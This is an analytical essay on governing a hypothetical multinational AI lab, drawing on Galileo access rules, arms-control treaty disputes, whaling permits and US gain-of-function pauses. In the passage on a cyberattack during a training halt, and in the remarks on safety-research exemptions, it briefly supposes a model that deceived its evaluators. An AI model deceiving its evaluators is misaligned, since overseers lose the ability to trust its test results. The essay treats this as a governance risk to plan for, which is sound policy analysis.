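Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, takes nearly the opposite approach. It has an open signal for everyone and an encrypted one, the Public Regulated Service (PRS), for users that governments authorise. The EU decision on access, available on EUR-Lex, gives the member states and the main EU institutions "unlimited and uninterrupted" access worldwide. Each state decides who may use the service and for what purposes, including security, as long as it follows common minimum standards. Other countries and international organisations need a separate agreement.

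According to the text on EU Monitor, the decision distinguishes participants, which are states or institutions with access, from users, which are people or organisations that a participant has authorised to own or use a receiver. Britain's 2018 rules, for example, allowed a minister to license users, investigate them and enforce the conditions.

Britain then lost its access by leaving the EU. Bates's *Britain 'at risk of being shut out'* reports that the European Commission warned in January 2018 that sharing highly sensitive information about the PRS with a non-member would be inappropriate. British officials objected that exclusion would breach the withdrawal deal of December 2017 and cost the EU an extra €1 billion, according to PoliticsHome's *Britain hits out at Brussels with 'strong objections' over Galileo satellite exclusion*. They also said Britain was ready to recover what it had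 already paid in.

The objections failed. A Commission decision of 2 October 2020 ended British access to the service before the post-Brexit transition period was over, according to the UK Space Agency's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Public Regulated Service (Galileo) (Revocation) Regulations 2022* (2022). Britain's existing licences ended, and the government repealed its rules in 2022. British phones can still use the open signal, but according to the government's guidance page *UK involvement in the EU Space Programme*, Britain doesn't use Galileo for defence or critical national infrastructure.

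A joint lab could copy this system by holding one deployment vote to open a government service, then letting each member choose its own users and uses. That would spare intelligence agencies from explaining each task to the other members. But seven members might approve the service expecting it to be used for medical research and detecting tax fraud, and later find that one of them was using it to monitor journalists. The members would have to rule out such uses in advance through common standards, and the lab would need a way to detect them.

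The British case also shows the value of keeping the model on the lab's computers. The EU controls the satellites and the encryption, so it could exclude a former member. A state that had a copy of a joint lab's weights would still have the model after it left.

### Free access or a deployment vote

Members have paid for the model, and some may have joined mainly to use it. Under Intelsat's first agreements in 1964, members received free access to inventions and technical data as well as a financial return on their investment. Members that can't use what they paid for may leave or put their money into a national project.

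Governments may also refuse to depend on a system that others can switch off. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the US government in the appeals case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier's power to withhold or restrict critical technology can endanger operations even if the supplier never intends sabotage. This is a serious objection to requiring a vote for each military use, since three members could withdraw their support in the middle of a war. It is a weaker reason to give governments a model the members have never approved, because a government shouldn't have come to depend on that model yet.

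If nine states pay for a model, each can reasonably expect a fair share of its benefits, but paying doesn't entitle one of them to use it before the others have agreed that it is safe. The need to verify safety justifies generous access for testing, but not letting an intelligence agency run the model on its daily work.

State use may also be more dangerous than public release. Unlike a company, a government can change the laws that limit how it uses a model, and it has police, weapons and large collections of personal data to connect to the model. Anthropic was worried about these combinations when it kept its two restrictions.

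Unequal access would also shift power among the members. If Forethought's project divided inference by equity, and the eight smaller founders held equal shares, the United States would get almost 28 times as much as each of them. Equal amounts of inference would reduce the difference in power but not remove it, because a state with large intelligence agencies has more uses for the model.

Free access would also give members less reason to release models to anyone else. If three members' agencies could already use an unreleased model, those members could block its deployment, lose very little themselves, and keep an advantage over every country outside the lab. They might vote against a safe model and cite safety as the reason. If blocking deployment also kept their own agencies from using the model, they would have a better reason to vote on its merits.

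On balance, every member should be free to test a model under the lab's supervision and to read the results of everyone's tests. Running a model for state purposes should count as deployment, although members could approve a category of uses in one vote. Giving a member the weights needs a separate vote, because a state that only wants to run the model doesn't need a copy.

### A cyberattack during a halt

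Suppose four members have halted training of the successor because it has become unexpectedly good at hacking. Two weeks later, attackers shut down the hospital networks of one member state. Its government asks for 72 hours of access to the successor's latest checkpoint, which finds software flaws better than any approved model. Five other members support the request, and three oppose it.

If the halt covers only training, it does not block the government's request. If state use counts as deployment, the request falls one vote short. If state use is an ordinary decision, the request passes six to three. If owners have a right of access, the government could have started without asking. The government has a strong case, but the ability that would help it find how the attackers got in is the same one that led to the halt.

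The lab could first try the best approved model, which may be good enough. If it isn't, the lab's staff could run the checkpoint on samples of the malicious software and send back tested repairs. The government would receive results without using the checkpoint, but it would have to reveal details of its networks. The lab would also need authority for its staff to use the checkpoint.

If the attack spread too fast for that, the government might need agents that could work directly on its hospital computers. This would be deployment, so the charter would need an emergency rule to allow it. The rule might let five members approve 72 hours of defensive use but require seven votes for any extension. The six supporters could then approve the first three days but not a fourth. Without the seven-vote requirement, they could keep renewing the emergency and never need a deployment vote.

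The meaning of "defensive" would also be open to dispute. The government might want the agents to break into the attackers' servers in another country and delete the stolen records, and could sincerely call this defence. The lab could avoid most of that argument by giving the agents access only to the government's own networks. If the agents discovered a flaw in widely used software, the lab should tell the other members when it tells the government. Otherwise, the government would leave the emergency with a new way to attack them.

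The government might also ask for a copy of the weights in case the attackers cut its connection to the lab. That request should fail under the emergency rule, because the government would still have the copy after the attack ended. It could ask for a backup connection instead.

The members would have to agree on these rules before an attack. Emil Michael, a senior US defence official, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told his department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two restrictions. The department said this gave Anthropic an approval role in operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Even so, a government under attack would probably object to having to call eight others for permission.

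The decision should also depend on the reason for the halt. A checkpoint whose only problem is that it is too good at hacking may be acceptable to use for three days under close supervision. But if the members halted training because the model deceived its evaluators, connecting it to hospital computers during a crisis could make the attack worse, and the lab should use an older model even if that model finds fewer flaws.

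## Disputes over prohibited activities in arms control

Arms control treaties ban some activities and permit others that look very similar, and states have argued for a century about which activities are banned. The disputes described here concern nuclear tests, missile defence, biological and chemical weapons, and aircraft carriers. They are well known because the treaties' wording caused trouble, so they show how definitions can fail, but not how often. The parties were mostly rivals working on their own territory, whereas the members of a joint lab would share a building, staff and computer logs. This should make it easier for the members to establish what happened, but they would still have to agree on how to classify it.

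### The nuclear test ban

Article I of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The treaty doesn't define an explosion. According to the US government's commentary on the article, American negotiators decided at the outset that a technical definition was unnecessary and would probably cause problems.

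The treaty also bans "any other nuclear explosion", so a state cannot avoid the ban by calling a weapon test peaceful. India had called its 1974 test a peaceful nuclear explosion, and China wanted the treaty to permit explosions for civilian purposes. China eventually gave way, since any nuclear explosion can have military benefits. A later conference may reconsider the question, but only by consensus, so a single state can keep the ban in place.

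Negotiators argued longer over very small explosions. In a hydronuclear experiment, scientists use conventional explosives to compress nuclear material so that it releases only a tiny amount of nuclear energy. The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), a report written during the talks, lists the largest yield each nuclear power wanted to permit, measured as a weight of TNT.

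| State | Largest yield it wanted to permit |
|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kilograms |
| United Kingdom | 40 to 50 kilograms |
| Russia | 10 tons |
| France | Reportedly 100 to 300 tons |
| China | Officially none, but reportedly hundreds of tons if others insisted on a threshold |

France's upper figure was more than 100,000 times the American one. Many delegations objected even to the American figure of 1.8 kilograms, because they believed American scientists were skilled enough to learn a lot about weapon design from such a small experiment. China also rejected it, which left President Clinton to choose between a much higher limit and a limit of zero. Expert advisers had told his government that tests below a kiloton would do little to keep the weapons safe, and France's plan to resume testing had caused an international outcry. France and the United States backed zero in August 1995,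 and Britain followed in September. Members of a joint lab might similarly find it easier to agree on "no changes to weights" than on a number of FLOP, although such a halt would stop useful safety experiments.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) explains that the United States takes "zero yield" to mean no test with a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each split causes an average of 0.9 more, one split leads to about ten in total and the reaction dies out. If each causes 1.1 more, the reaction is almost 14,000 times as large after 100 generations. Subcritical experiments stay below the point where the reaction can grow. By May 2024, the United States had carried out 34 of them under its moratorium.

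The commentary on *Article I* also permits computer modelling, laser fusion and work with research reactors, even where these release nuclear energy. Some pulsed reactors briefly run a supercritical reaction, so physics alone doesn't always distinguish permitted activities from prohibited ones. States also rely on a shared understanding that a reactor is not a bomb.

Preparing for a test is also lawful. Negotiators rejected a ban on preparations as unnecessary, too hard to define and too expensive to verify, and the United States wanted to remain able to resume testing. A training halt with the same gap would let a lab collect data, write code and reserve chips for its next run, then start that run on the day the halt ended.

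Sources disagree about whether the nuclear powers interpret the test ban treaty the same way for the smallest tests. The Daily Signal objects that the treaty doesn't define what it bans. The Congressional Research Service, citing a National Academies report, writes that Russia and China may consider hydronuclear experiments lawful. Kimball (2019), who directs the Arms Control Association, replies that the ban covers tests of every yield and that governments all interpret it that way.

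The argument became much more serious in October 2025, when President Trump told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Nuclear Testing*, note that at first it seemed he might have meant missile flight tests. On 6 February 2026 a senior State Department official said Trump had meant secret Russian and Chinese explosions. DiNanno (2026), in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, accused China of conducting and hiding one such test on 22 June 2020. A colleague, Christopher Yeaw, then ruled out returning to enormous atmospheric tests but said the United States would follow the standard set by China or Russia, according to AFP's *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges* (2026). China's ambassador called the accusation a pretext for American testing, the Star Tribune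 reported.

The seismic evidence is inconclusive. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the treaty's monitoring network recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart that day, and that the Norwegian institute NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute a test. The United States says China muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground chamber. In rock, this can make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a 400-ton test would look like one of 10 to 20 tons. *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (Floyd, 2026) puts the network's detection limit for nuclear tests at about 500 tonnes.

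Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation, points out that its designers expected this problem and provided for on-site inspections. But inspections can begin only once the treaty is in force. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) counts 179 ratifications, but of the 44 states that must ratify, eight haven't and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. Signatories still have a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The five main nuclear powers said in 2016 that a test would do so, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026).

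So far each government has judged the evidence for itself. In September 2026 the US nuclear weapons agency set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its detection of muffled tests (NNSA, 2026). By October the United States was pressing China to accept reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). A halt in a joint lab could run into the same problem if a member fine-tuned a copied model in its own data centre and the others could see only that the chips were busy. Their suspicion might lead them to resume training too.

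### Missile defence and the word "currently"

The 1972 *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (ABM Treaty) barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territories against nuclear missiles. Each could defend two sites, later reduced to one, with at most 100 interceptors per site. Article V forbade them to "develop, test, or deploy" defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. Article II defined an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.

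The negotiators knew that other technologies, such as lasers, might replace these parts. Agreed Statement D, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts*, covers future systems "based on other physical principles". If either country created one, the two would discuss specific limits on it.

In 1983 President Reagan began a research programme on missile defence that included weapons in space. In a television interview on 6 October 1985, his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty permitted the development and testing of systems based on new physical principles. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, worked out the legal case for this view, which became known as the broad interpretation.

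Supporters of the broad interpretation argued that "ABM system" meant the three components listed in Article II, so Article V didn't apply to a laser in orbit. In their view, only Agreed Statement D applied, and it required discussion before deployment but didn't forbid tests. They added that the statement would have been unnecessary if Article II already covered every future technology.

Supporters of the narrow interpretation pointed to the word "currently". In their view, Article II defined a system by its function and listed the 1972 components only as examples, so Article V banned testing any space-based defence. Agreed Statement D still had a use under this reading. The treaty allowed research and tests on fixed, land-based systems, and the statement prevented a country from deploying a land-based laser before the two countries had agreed on limits. This is the more natural reading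 of the text because it gives both "currently" and the statement a purpose.

Article XIII of the treaty assigned ambiguous situations to the Standing Consultative Commission, but the commission could not settle this dispute because it consisted of the two parties and needed both to agree. The Soviet Union rejected the broad reading, as did Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators. Eight days after McFarlane's interview, Secretary of State George Shultz called the broad reading fully justified but said the research programme would keep to the narrow one. In 1987 Senator Sam Nunn studied the record of the 1972 ratification and concluded that the Senate had approved the treaty on the narrow reading. Congress then refused to fund tests that went beyond that reading, and the Clinton administration formally returned to it in 1993.

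Congress could enforce its view because it controlled the money. In a joint lab, a group of members with a veto over the budget could do the same, whatever the charter's rules on classification. The case also shows the risk of including a list of examples in a definition. If a charter defined training as "changing what a model can do, currently by pretraining, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning", five members could use Sofaer's argument to exclude any method invented later.

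A second dispute was over the stated purpose of a Soviet radar. The treaty required early-warning radars to stand at the edge of a country and face outwards, because a radar in the interior could help direct a missile defence. It exempted radars that tracked objects in space. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the Siberian interior. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space, but its location and direction suited early warning much better. Soviet leaders admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The Americans could make a strong case without seeing secret Soviet plans, because the radar's purpose was visible in its design.

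By the 1990s both countries also wanted defences against shorter-range missiles, which the treaty didn't limit. But Article VI forbade giving such defences the ability to counter strategic missiles, or testing them "in an ABM mode", and the treaty set no numerical threshold for that ability. In September 1997 the United States, Russia and three other former Soviet republics signed agreements that set one. A defence with interceptors no faster than 3 kilometres per second was lawful if its owner tested it only against targets with a speed of up to 5 kilometres per second and a range of up to 3,500 kilometres. Intercontinental missiles reach about 7 kilometres per second. The same target limits applied to tests of systems with faster interceptors, but each country would judge for itself whether such a system complied.

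These figures applied to tests, which the other side could observe. But they limited only what an interceptor had demonstrated, and one that hit a 5-kilometre-per-second target might also hit a faster one. A lab that classified models by their test scores would have the same problem, because a test with a small token budget can miss much of what a model can do.

The State Department hoped the 1997 agreements would help persuade Russia's parliament to ratify START II, a nuclear arms reduction treaty, according to a text republished by the Acronym Institute. But Clinton never sent the agreements to the Senate, and they never took effect. Even careful definitions depended on both countries still wanting the limits, and President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the whole ABM Treaty in December 2001. The United States left the following June, as Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile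 Treaty (1972)* recounts.

### Germs and chemicals defined by purpose

Many germs and poisons have ordinary uses. Doctors treat muscle spasms with botulinum toxin, one of the deadliest substances known, and cities disinfect their water with chlorine. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 therefore define what they ban mainly by purpose, an approach known as the general purpose criterion.

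Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids states from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A drug company could justify a minute quantity of botulinum toxin, but it would struggle to justify a kilogram. The article also bans weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, every toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

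The Chemical Weapons Convention also has lists, called schedules, but they mainly determine what states must declare and open to inspection. In 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that was not on any schedule. It still counted as a chemical weapon because of how the attackers intended to use it. The parties added Novichoks to the schedules, effective in 2020. Chlorine has never been on the schedules, but it became a chemical weapon when attackers dropped it on towns in Syria.

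The drawback of banning activities by their purpose is that outsiders can't see a purpose. The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it through Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The convention clearly prohibited this work but has no inspectors who could have detected it. The programme continued until after President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

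It can be harder to determine whether a ban covers defensive research. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed three secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs, the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts to see whether terrorists could do so, and defence officials planned to reproduce a strain of anthrax that might resist the American vaccine. The government said all three were lawful because their purpose was protection. Critics replied that the Biological Weapons Convention's exception for protective purposes covers germs and toxins but not delivery devices, and that a rival could not distinguish this work from preparation for an attack. Government lawyers had disagreed about whether the bomblet was legal. No international body ruled on the projects, so the American government's interpretation stood.

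Russia made a similar accusation in 2022 about US-supported laboratories in Ukraine. The United States and Ukraine said the laboratories studied diseases to protect public health. A special meeting of the convention's members reached no agreement, and the UN Security Council then declined to investigate, with two votes in favour, three against and ten abstentions. The convention has no inspection system, so Russia, whose accusation was probably false, could rely on the same wording as easily as a state with a real complaint.

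Tear gas caused a different dispute, over what counts as warfare. The chemical convention lets police use riot-control agents, which cause irritation that soon passes, but forbids their use "as a method of warfare", a phrase it doesn't define. An American executive order from 1975 allows troops to use them in war in defensive situations to save lives, for example to control rioting prisoners or to rescue a pilot. When the Senate approved the convention in 1997, it insisted that this order remain in force. Many other parties consider at least some of those uses warfare. In November 2024 the convention's inspectors confirmed that samples from a Ukrainian trench contained CS, a common tear gas. Ukraine accused Russia of using it on the battlefield, which Russia denied. Using tear gas to drive soldiers out of a trench is warfare under any reasonable reading, so the two countries mainly disagreed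 about who did it.

The dispute over the Chemical Weapons Convention's exception for law enforcement had a clearer result. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped a powerful anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding about 800 hostages, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia treated this as a police operation. Other states worried that armies could develop such chemicals and claim they were for policing. In 2021 the convention's members voted by 85 to 10, with Russia opposed, that using aerosols of these drugs, which act on the brain, is inconsistent with the exception. The decision does not cover tear gas.

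A joint lab that exempted "safety research" would be relying on a general purpose criterion, and the bomblet suggests that this would lead to disputes, because researchers sometimes have to build a dangerous model to protect people against one. The conventions' reference to types and quantities would help a little, since a lab studying deception doesn't need to run its deceptive model on 10,000 chips. It would help much less with a small fine-tune that creates a dangerous ability.

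### Japan's small aircraft carrier

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the total tonnage of their aircraft carriers. Japan could have 81,000 tons, and the United States and Britain could have 135,000 each. The treaty defined a carrier as a warship of more than 10,000 tons "designed for the specific and exclusive purpose of carrying aircraft", so a smaller ship could carry aircraft without counting toward the limit.

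By the late 1920s, Japan's two large carriers, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took up about 54,000 tons of its treaty allowance for carriers. The navy then designed a third, *Ryūjō*, at about 8,000 tons. It would have used another tenth of the allowance, but the treaty's definition of a carrier excluded it, so Japan could have built as many more ships like it as it could afford. Japan's reading of the treaty was correct and didn't depend on misdescribing the ship, so the other navies had no grounds for a complaint under the treaty.

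The London Naval Treaty of April 1930 removed the displacement threshold by defining a carrier as any surface warship designed exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement". *Ryūjō*, already under construction, now counted towards Japan's total. The Japanese navy had also decided to fit twice as many aircraft into the small hull, which made the ship top-heavy, and had to rebuild it soon after completion. Designing the ship to stay below the threshold had made it worse, much as splitting a training run to stay below a FLOP limit would make the run somewhat slower and less efficient.

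The new definition left other loopholes. Because it covered only ships designed exclusively for aircraft, the London treaty needed a separate rule for cruisers with flight decks, and it let each navy fit such decks to up to a quarter of its cruiser tonnage. The US Navy designed such a ship but never built it. In the mid-1930s Japan built submarine tenders that shipyards could quickly convert into carriers, and it converted several of them shortly before entering the Second World War or during it. While they served as tenders, they did not count as carriers under any definition based on a ship's present purpose.

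The United States also stretched an exception in the Washington treaty, which allowed an extra 3,000 tons on existing capital ships for protection against aircraft and submarines. The US Navy claimed this allowance for *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, two unfinished battlecruisers that it was converting into carriers, and so raised them from the 33,000-ton limit to about 36,000 tons. The allowance provided real protection but also extra capacity, just as work under a halt's safety exemption can improve both safety and capability.

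### Tests by number, purpose and list

The treaties mostly combined several kinds of test, but the loopholes can be traced to particular parts of their definitions.

| Kind of test | Where states used it | What it let through |
|---|---|---|
| Number above zero | Carriers over 10,000 tons | A carrier of 8,000 tons |
| Number above zero | Speed and range of targets in missile-defence tests | Untested ability against faster missiles |
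| Number set at zero | Nuclear yield | Subcritical experiments, simulation and preparations |
| Purpose | Germs and toxins | Weapons work under a civilian or defensive label |
| List | Chemicals that states must declare | Novichoks until 2020, and chlorine |

Numerical limits were the clearest rules, but they also allowed the most legal evasion. Japan could plan the carrier *Ryūjō* years ahead because it knew exactly where the limit was, and the other navies could do nothing until they renegotiated. A FLOP threshold in a lab's charter would work the same way, except that engineers can redesign a training run in days, so the lab's members would need to be able to change the threshold much faster than navies could hold a conference.

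Defining prohibited activities by their purpose left fewer gaps on paper. The Biological Weapons Convention has needed no amendment to cover genetic engineering, which barely existed when states signed it. But this criterion also gave states the most room to choose how they described an activity, and it did little to stop Biopreparat. Members of a joint lab could check a stated purpose more easily, because they could read the experiment plans, question the researchers and find out whether a model had left the safety team. The Americans had much less evidence at Krasnoyarsk, mainly satellite photographs and a visit by congressmen in 1987, but they could still see that the design contradicted the stated purpose.

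Lists were useful for routine checks, since an inspector can look for a named chemical without guessing at anyone's intentions. They failed as complete definitions whenever technology changed. That happened to the chemical schedules over several decades, and it would probably happen to a list of training methods within a year or two. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses its lists for inspections and a purpose test for the ban itself, so an unlisted nerve agent does not have to be declared but is still illegal. The convention also limits each state to a total of one tonne of the most dangerous listed chemicals for all permitted purposes. This limit applies even if a government falsely claims that its stock of a listed nerve agent is for protective research.

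## Research exemptions under the whaling and virus research moratoria

The Biological Weapons Convention left each government to judge its own defensive research. The moratorium on commercial whaling largely left governments to judge their own research whaling until 2014, when an international court examined one country's research permits and rejected them. The United States halted funding for some experiments on dangerous viruses in 2014 and again in 2025. In each case, people who wanted to continue had to argue that the halt didn't cover their work.

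### Japan's permits for research whaling

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, which regulates whaling under a 1946 convention, set all catch limits for commercial whaling to zero. A member that objects to such a change isn't bound by it. Japan objected but withdrew its objection in 1986, and the following season it began an Antarctic research programme called JARPA.

Article VIII of the convention lets any member government give its nationals a permit to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", on whatever conditions it "thinks fit", and the rest of the convention doesn't apply to whaling under that permit. The government must show proposed permits to the commission's Scientific Committee, which can only comment on them. Whalers may also sell the meat.

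JARPA killed more than 6,700 minke whales in 18 years. Its successor, JARPA II, began in November 2005, about doubled the minke target and added two species. The table's figures are from the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014).

| Species | Target per season | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Minke | 850 | 853 in 2005–06, about 450 in each of the next several seasons, 170 in 2010–11, 103 in 2012–13 |
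| Fin | 50 | 18 in the first seven seasons combined |
| Humpback | 50 | None |

Japan's catch fell short partly because protest ships obstructed the hunt and the factory ship had trouble hauling large whales aboard. But Japan never lowered its targets to match.

### The judgment in Australia v. Japan

Australia sued in 2010 at the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states. It asked the Court to recognise whaling as scientific research only if it had achievable objectives important to conservation, appropriate methods, peer review and no harmful effect on whale stocks. The Court thought these criteria described good research but did not define research, and it declined to write its own definition.

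The court asked whether the whaling programme involved scientific research and, if so, whether its design and implementation, including the number of whales killed, were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. A government couldn't settle either question by giving its own opinion.

Answering the second question doesn't require finding out what officials privately wanted. The Court accepted that governments often have several motives, and that selling meat to fund research doesn't disqualify a programme. But the research objectives alone had to justify the scale of the killing, so if a study needed 200 whales, a government couldn't justify killing 850 by its wish to sell more meat.

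JARPA II passed the first part of the test. The Court also accepted that researchers could obtain some of the data only by killing whales. The programme failed the second part for several reasons:

- Its objectives overlapped heavily with JARPA's, and Japan couldn't explain why they required so many more whales. It had also started JARPA II before the Scientific Committee finished reviewing JARPA.
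- By Japan's own calculations, the fin and humpback samples were too small to produce the information it wanted. Experts for both sides agreed that Japan hadn't been transparent about how it chose the minke number.
- The Court found no evidence that Japan had studied whether methods such as biopsies and satellite tags could replace some of the killing.
- Japan said it could get meaningful results from its much smaller actual catches, which suggested that the targets were larger than the research needed.
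- After about 3,600 minke deaths, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, and neither concerned the programme's objectives.

By 12 votes to 4, the Court found that the permits fell outside Article VIII and ordered Japan to revoke them. It also decided, by 13 votes to 3, that Japan had submitted its plans for review correctly, but this didn't protect a programme the Court found unreasonable. Judge Hisashi Owada, one of the four dissenters, thought the majority had misunderstood the convention's basic character and used the wrong method to interpret it. He described a divide between those who think the convention's meaning has changed with attitudes to whaling and those who still read it as an agreement for managing a fishery.

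The Court also held that the bans cover all whaling except genuine research and aboriginal subsistence hunting, even though two of the three rules Japan had broken mention only "commercial" whaling. A state therefore can't avoid the bans by arguing that a programme that does not qualify as research is not commercial either. If a lab's charter were read the same way, the halt would cover training that failed to qualify as safety research.

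### Japan's later programme and withdrawal

Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic the next season. In late 2015 it began a new programme, NEWREP-A, with a target of 333 minke whales a year, well below JARPA II's 850 but more than three times the 2012–13 catch. The Court had ordered Japan to end JARPA II but had said only that it expected Japan to consider the judgment before issuing other permits. In October 2015 Japan excluded disputes about marine living resources from its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, which made a second case much harder to bring.

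The judgment didn't cover Japan's research whaling in the North Pacific. That programme continued and became NEWREP-NP in 2017, according to *Legality of Japan's Issuance of Introduction from the Sea (IFS) Certificates*, a brief by the Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group. The brief argues that the whalers sold the meat mainly for commercial purposes. The Institute of Cetacean Research, which ran the Antarctic hunts, defended their value in *Scientific contribution from JARPA/JARPAII/NEWREP-A* (2017).

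In 2016 the whaling commission declared that members would need its approval for research whaling, but it had no power to enforce this (The Maritime Executive, *Whaling Commission Wants Control of Scientific Permits*), and Japan continued. Japan had used the research exemption for three decades when it left the commission in June 2019. As a non-member it no longer needed the exemption, and it stopped hunting in the Antarctic and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The Fisheries Agency of Japan still sends catch data to the commission's Scientific Committee.

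### The 2014 pause and the 2017 review system

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. For example, a virologist might make a flu virus spread more easily between ferrets to learn which natural strains could start a pandemic. In October 2014 the White House paused new funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible in mammals by the respiratory route. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, a leading flu researcher, told Nature that he would comply once he understood which of his projects the pause affected. The White House was waiting for advice from two expert bodies, which expected to finish within a year, but the pause lasted more than three years.

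The virus research moratorium first stopped 21 projects at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. NIH later let ten of them continue, five on influenza and five on MERS. The head of a funding agency could make an exception for research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Some of the MERS projects adapted the virus to infect mice, because researchers needed sick mice to test drugs and vaccines. This work fit the moratorium's definition because it made the virus more harmful to a mammal, but its purpose was medical.

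NIH also decided in 2016 that the pause didn't cover a plan by EcoHealth Alliance, an American group, to combine parts of bat coronaviruses. It required the group to stop if a new virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 NIH said EcoHealth had failed to report a relevant result immediately, while EcoHealth said it had reported it. The numerical limit was of little use because NIH depended on the researchers to tell it about the result.

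In December 2017 the health department replaced the pause with a review system. NIH staff referred risky proposals to a departmental panel, which considered whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. The funding agency then made the final decision. The system exempted surveillance and vaccine development. The panel didn't publish its members' names. It reviewed only three projects in its first few years, either because very few were dangerous enough to qualify or because NIH staff referred too few of them.

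A broader policy followed in May 2024 and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. It required special review for more studies, but fewer than an earlier proposal would have, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). It also replaced the term "gain of function" with "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" because the old term was somewhat vague, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

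### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

One day before that date, President Trump ordered officials to replace it. His executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), returned to the older term and targeted "dangerous gain-of-function research". NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) ended support for such research in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest. NIH refused to consider requests for exceptions.

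Staff at NIH's infectious disease institute, who knew the projects best, then listed those that might meet the definition and removed some they judged did not. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* includes a statement in which NIH called this assessment inappropriate and said its deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had ordered the staff to submit the full list. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. Memoli flagged another 172 for possible suspension. Tuberculosis is an odd main target for a policy about catastrophic outbreaks, because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), a Chinese press report, reports that some of the halted projects studied antibodies and had no direct connection to a pathogen.

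The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement policy on 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order. By then the definition had changed several times.

| Rule | What it covers | Changes that matter | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | More harm or transmission in mammals | No new funding |
| 2017 system | Pathogens likely to spread widely and cause serious illness in people | Greater transmissibility or virulence | Extra review |
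| 2025 order | Any infectious agent or toxin that can cause disease | Research "seeks or achieves" one of seven outcomes | Suspension |
| 2026 policy | Any biological agent that can harm living things, supplies or natural resources | Research seeks, achieves or has "a substantial risk of achieving" one of the outcomes | Ban |

The seven outcomes include resistance to treatment, a wider range of hosts and the revival of an extinct pathogen. The order and the policy both cover such research only if it could cause significant harm to society. The 2026 policy also bans creating "mirror" organisms, whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life. It generally allows work done only on a computer, even the design of new biological agents, but applies once someone proposes to make one.

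Research that "could potentially" lead to one of the outcomes isn't banned but goes to a new independent body, which decides whether it counts as dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy describes potential as a "non-trivial likelihood" in the judgement of experts but doesn't define a "substantial risk". If a tuberculosis experiment had a 10% chance of producing a drug-resistant strain, its designer could not tell from the text whether it was banned or only needed review. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who favours stricter controls, as saying the policy could prove too permissive or too restrictive. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objects that the broad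 categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

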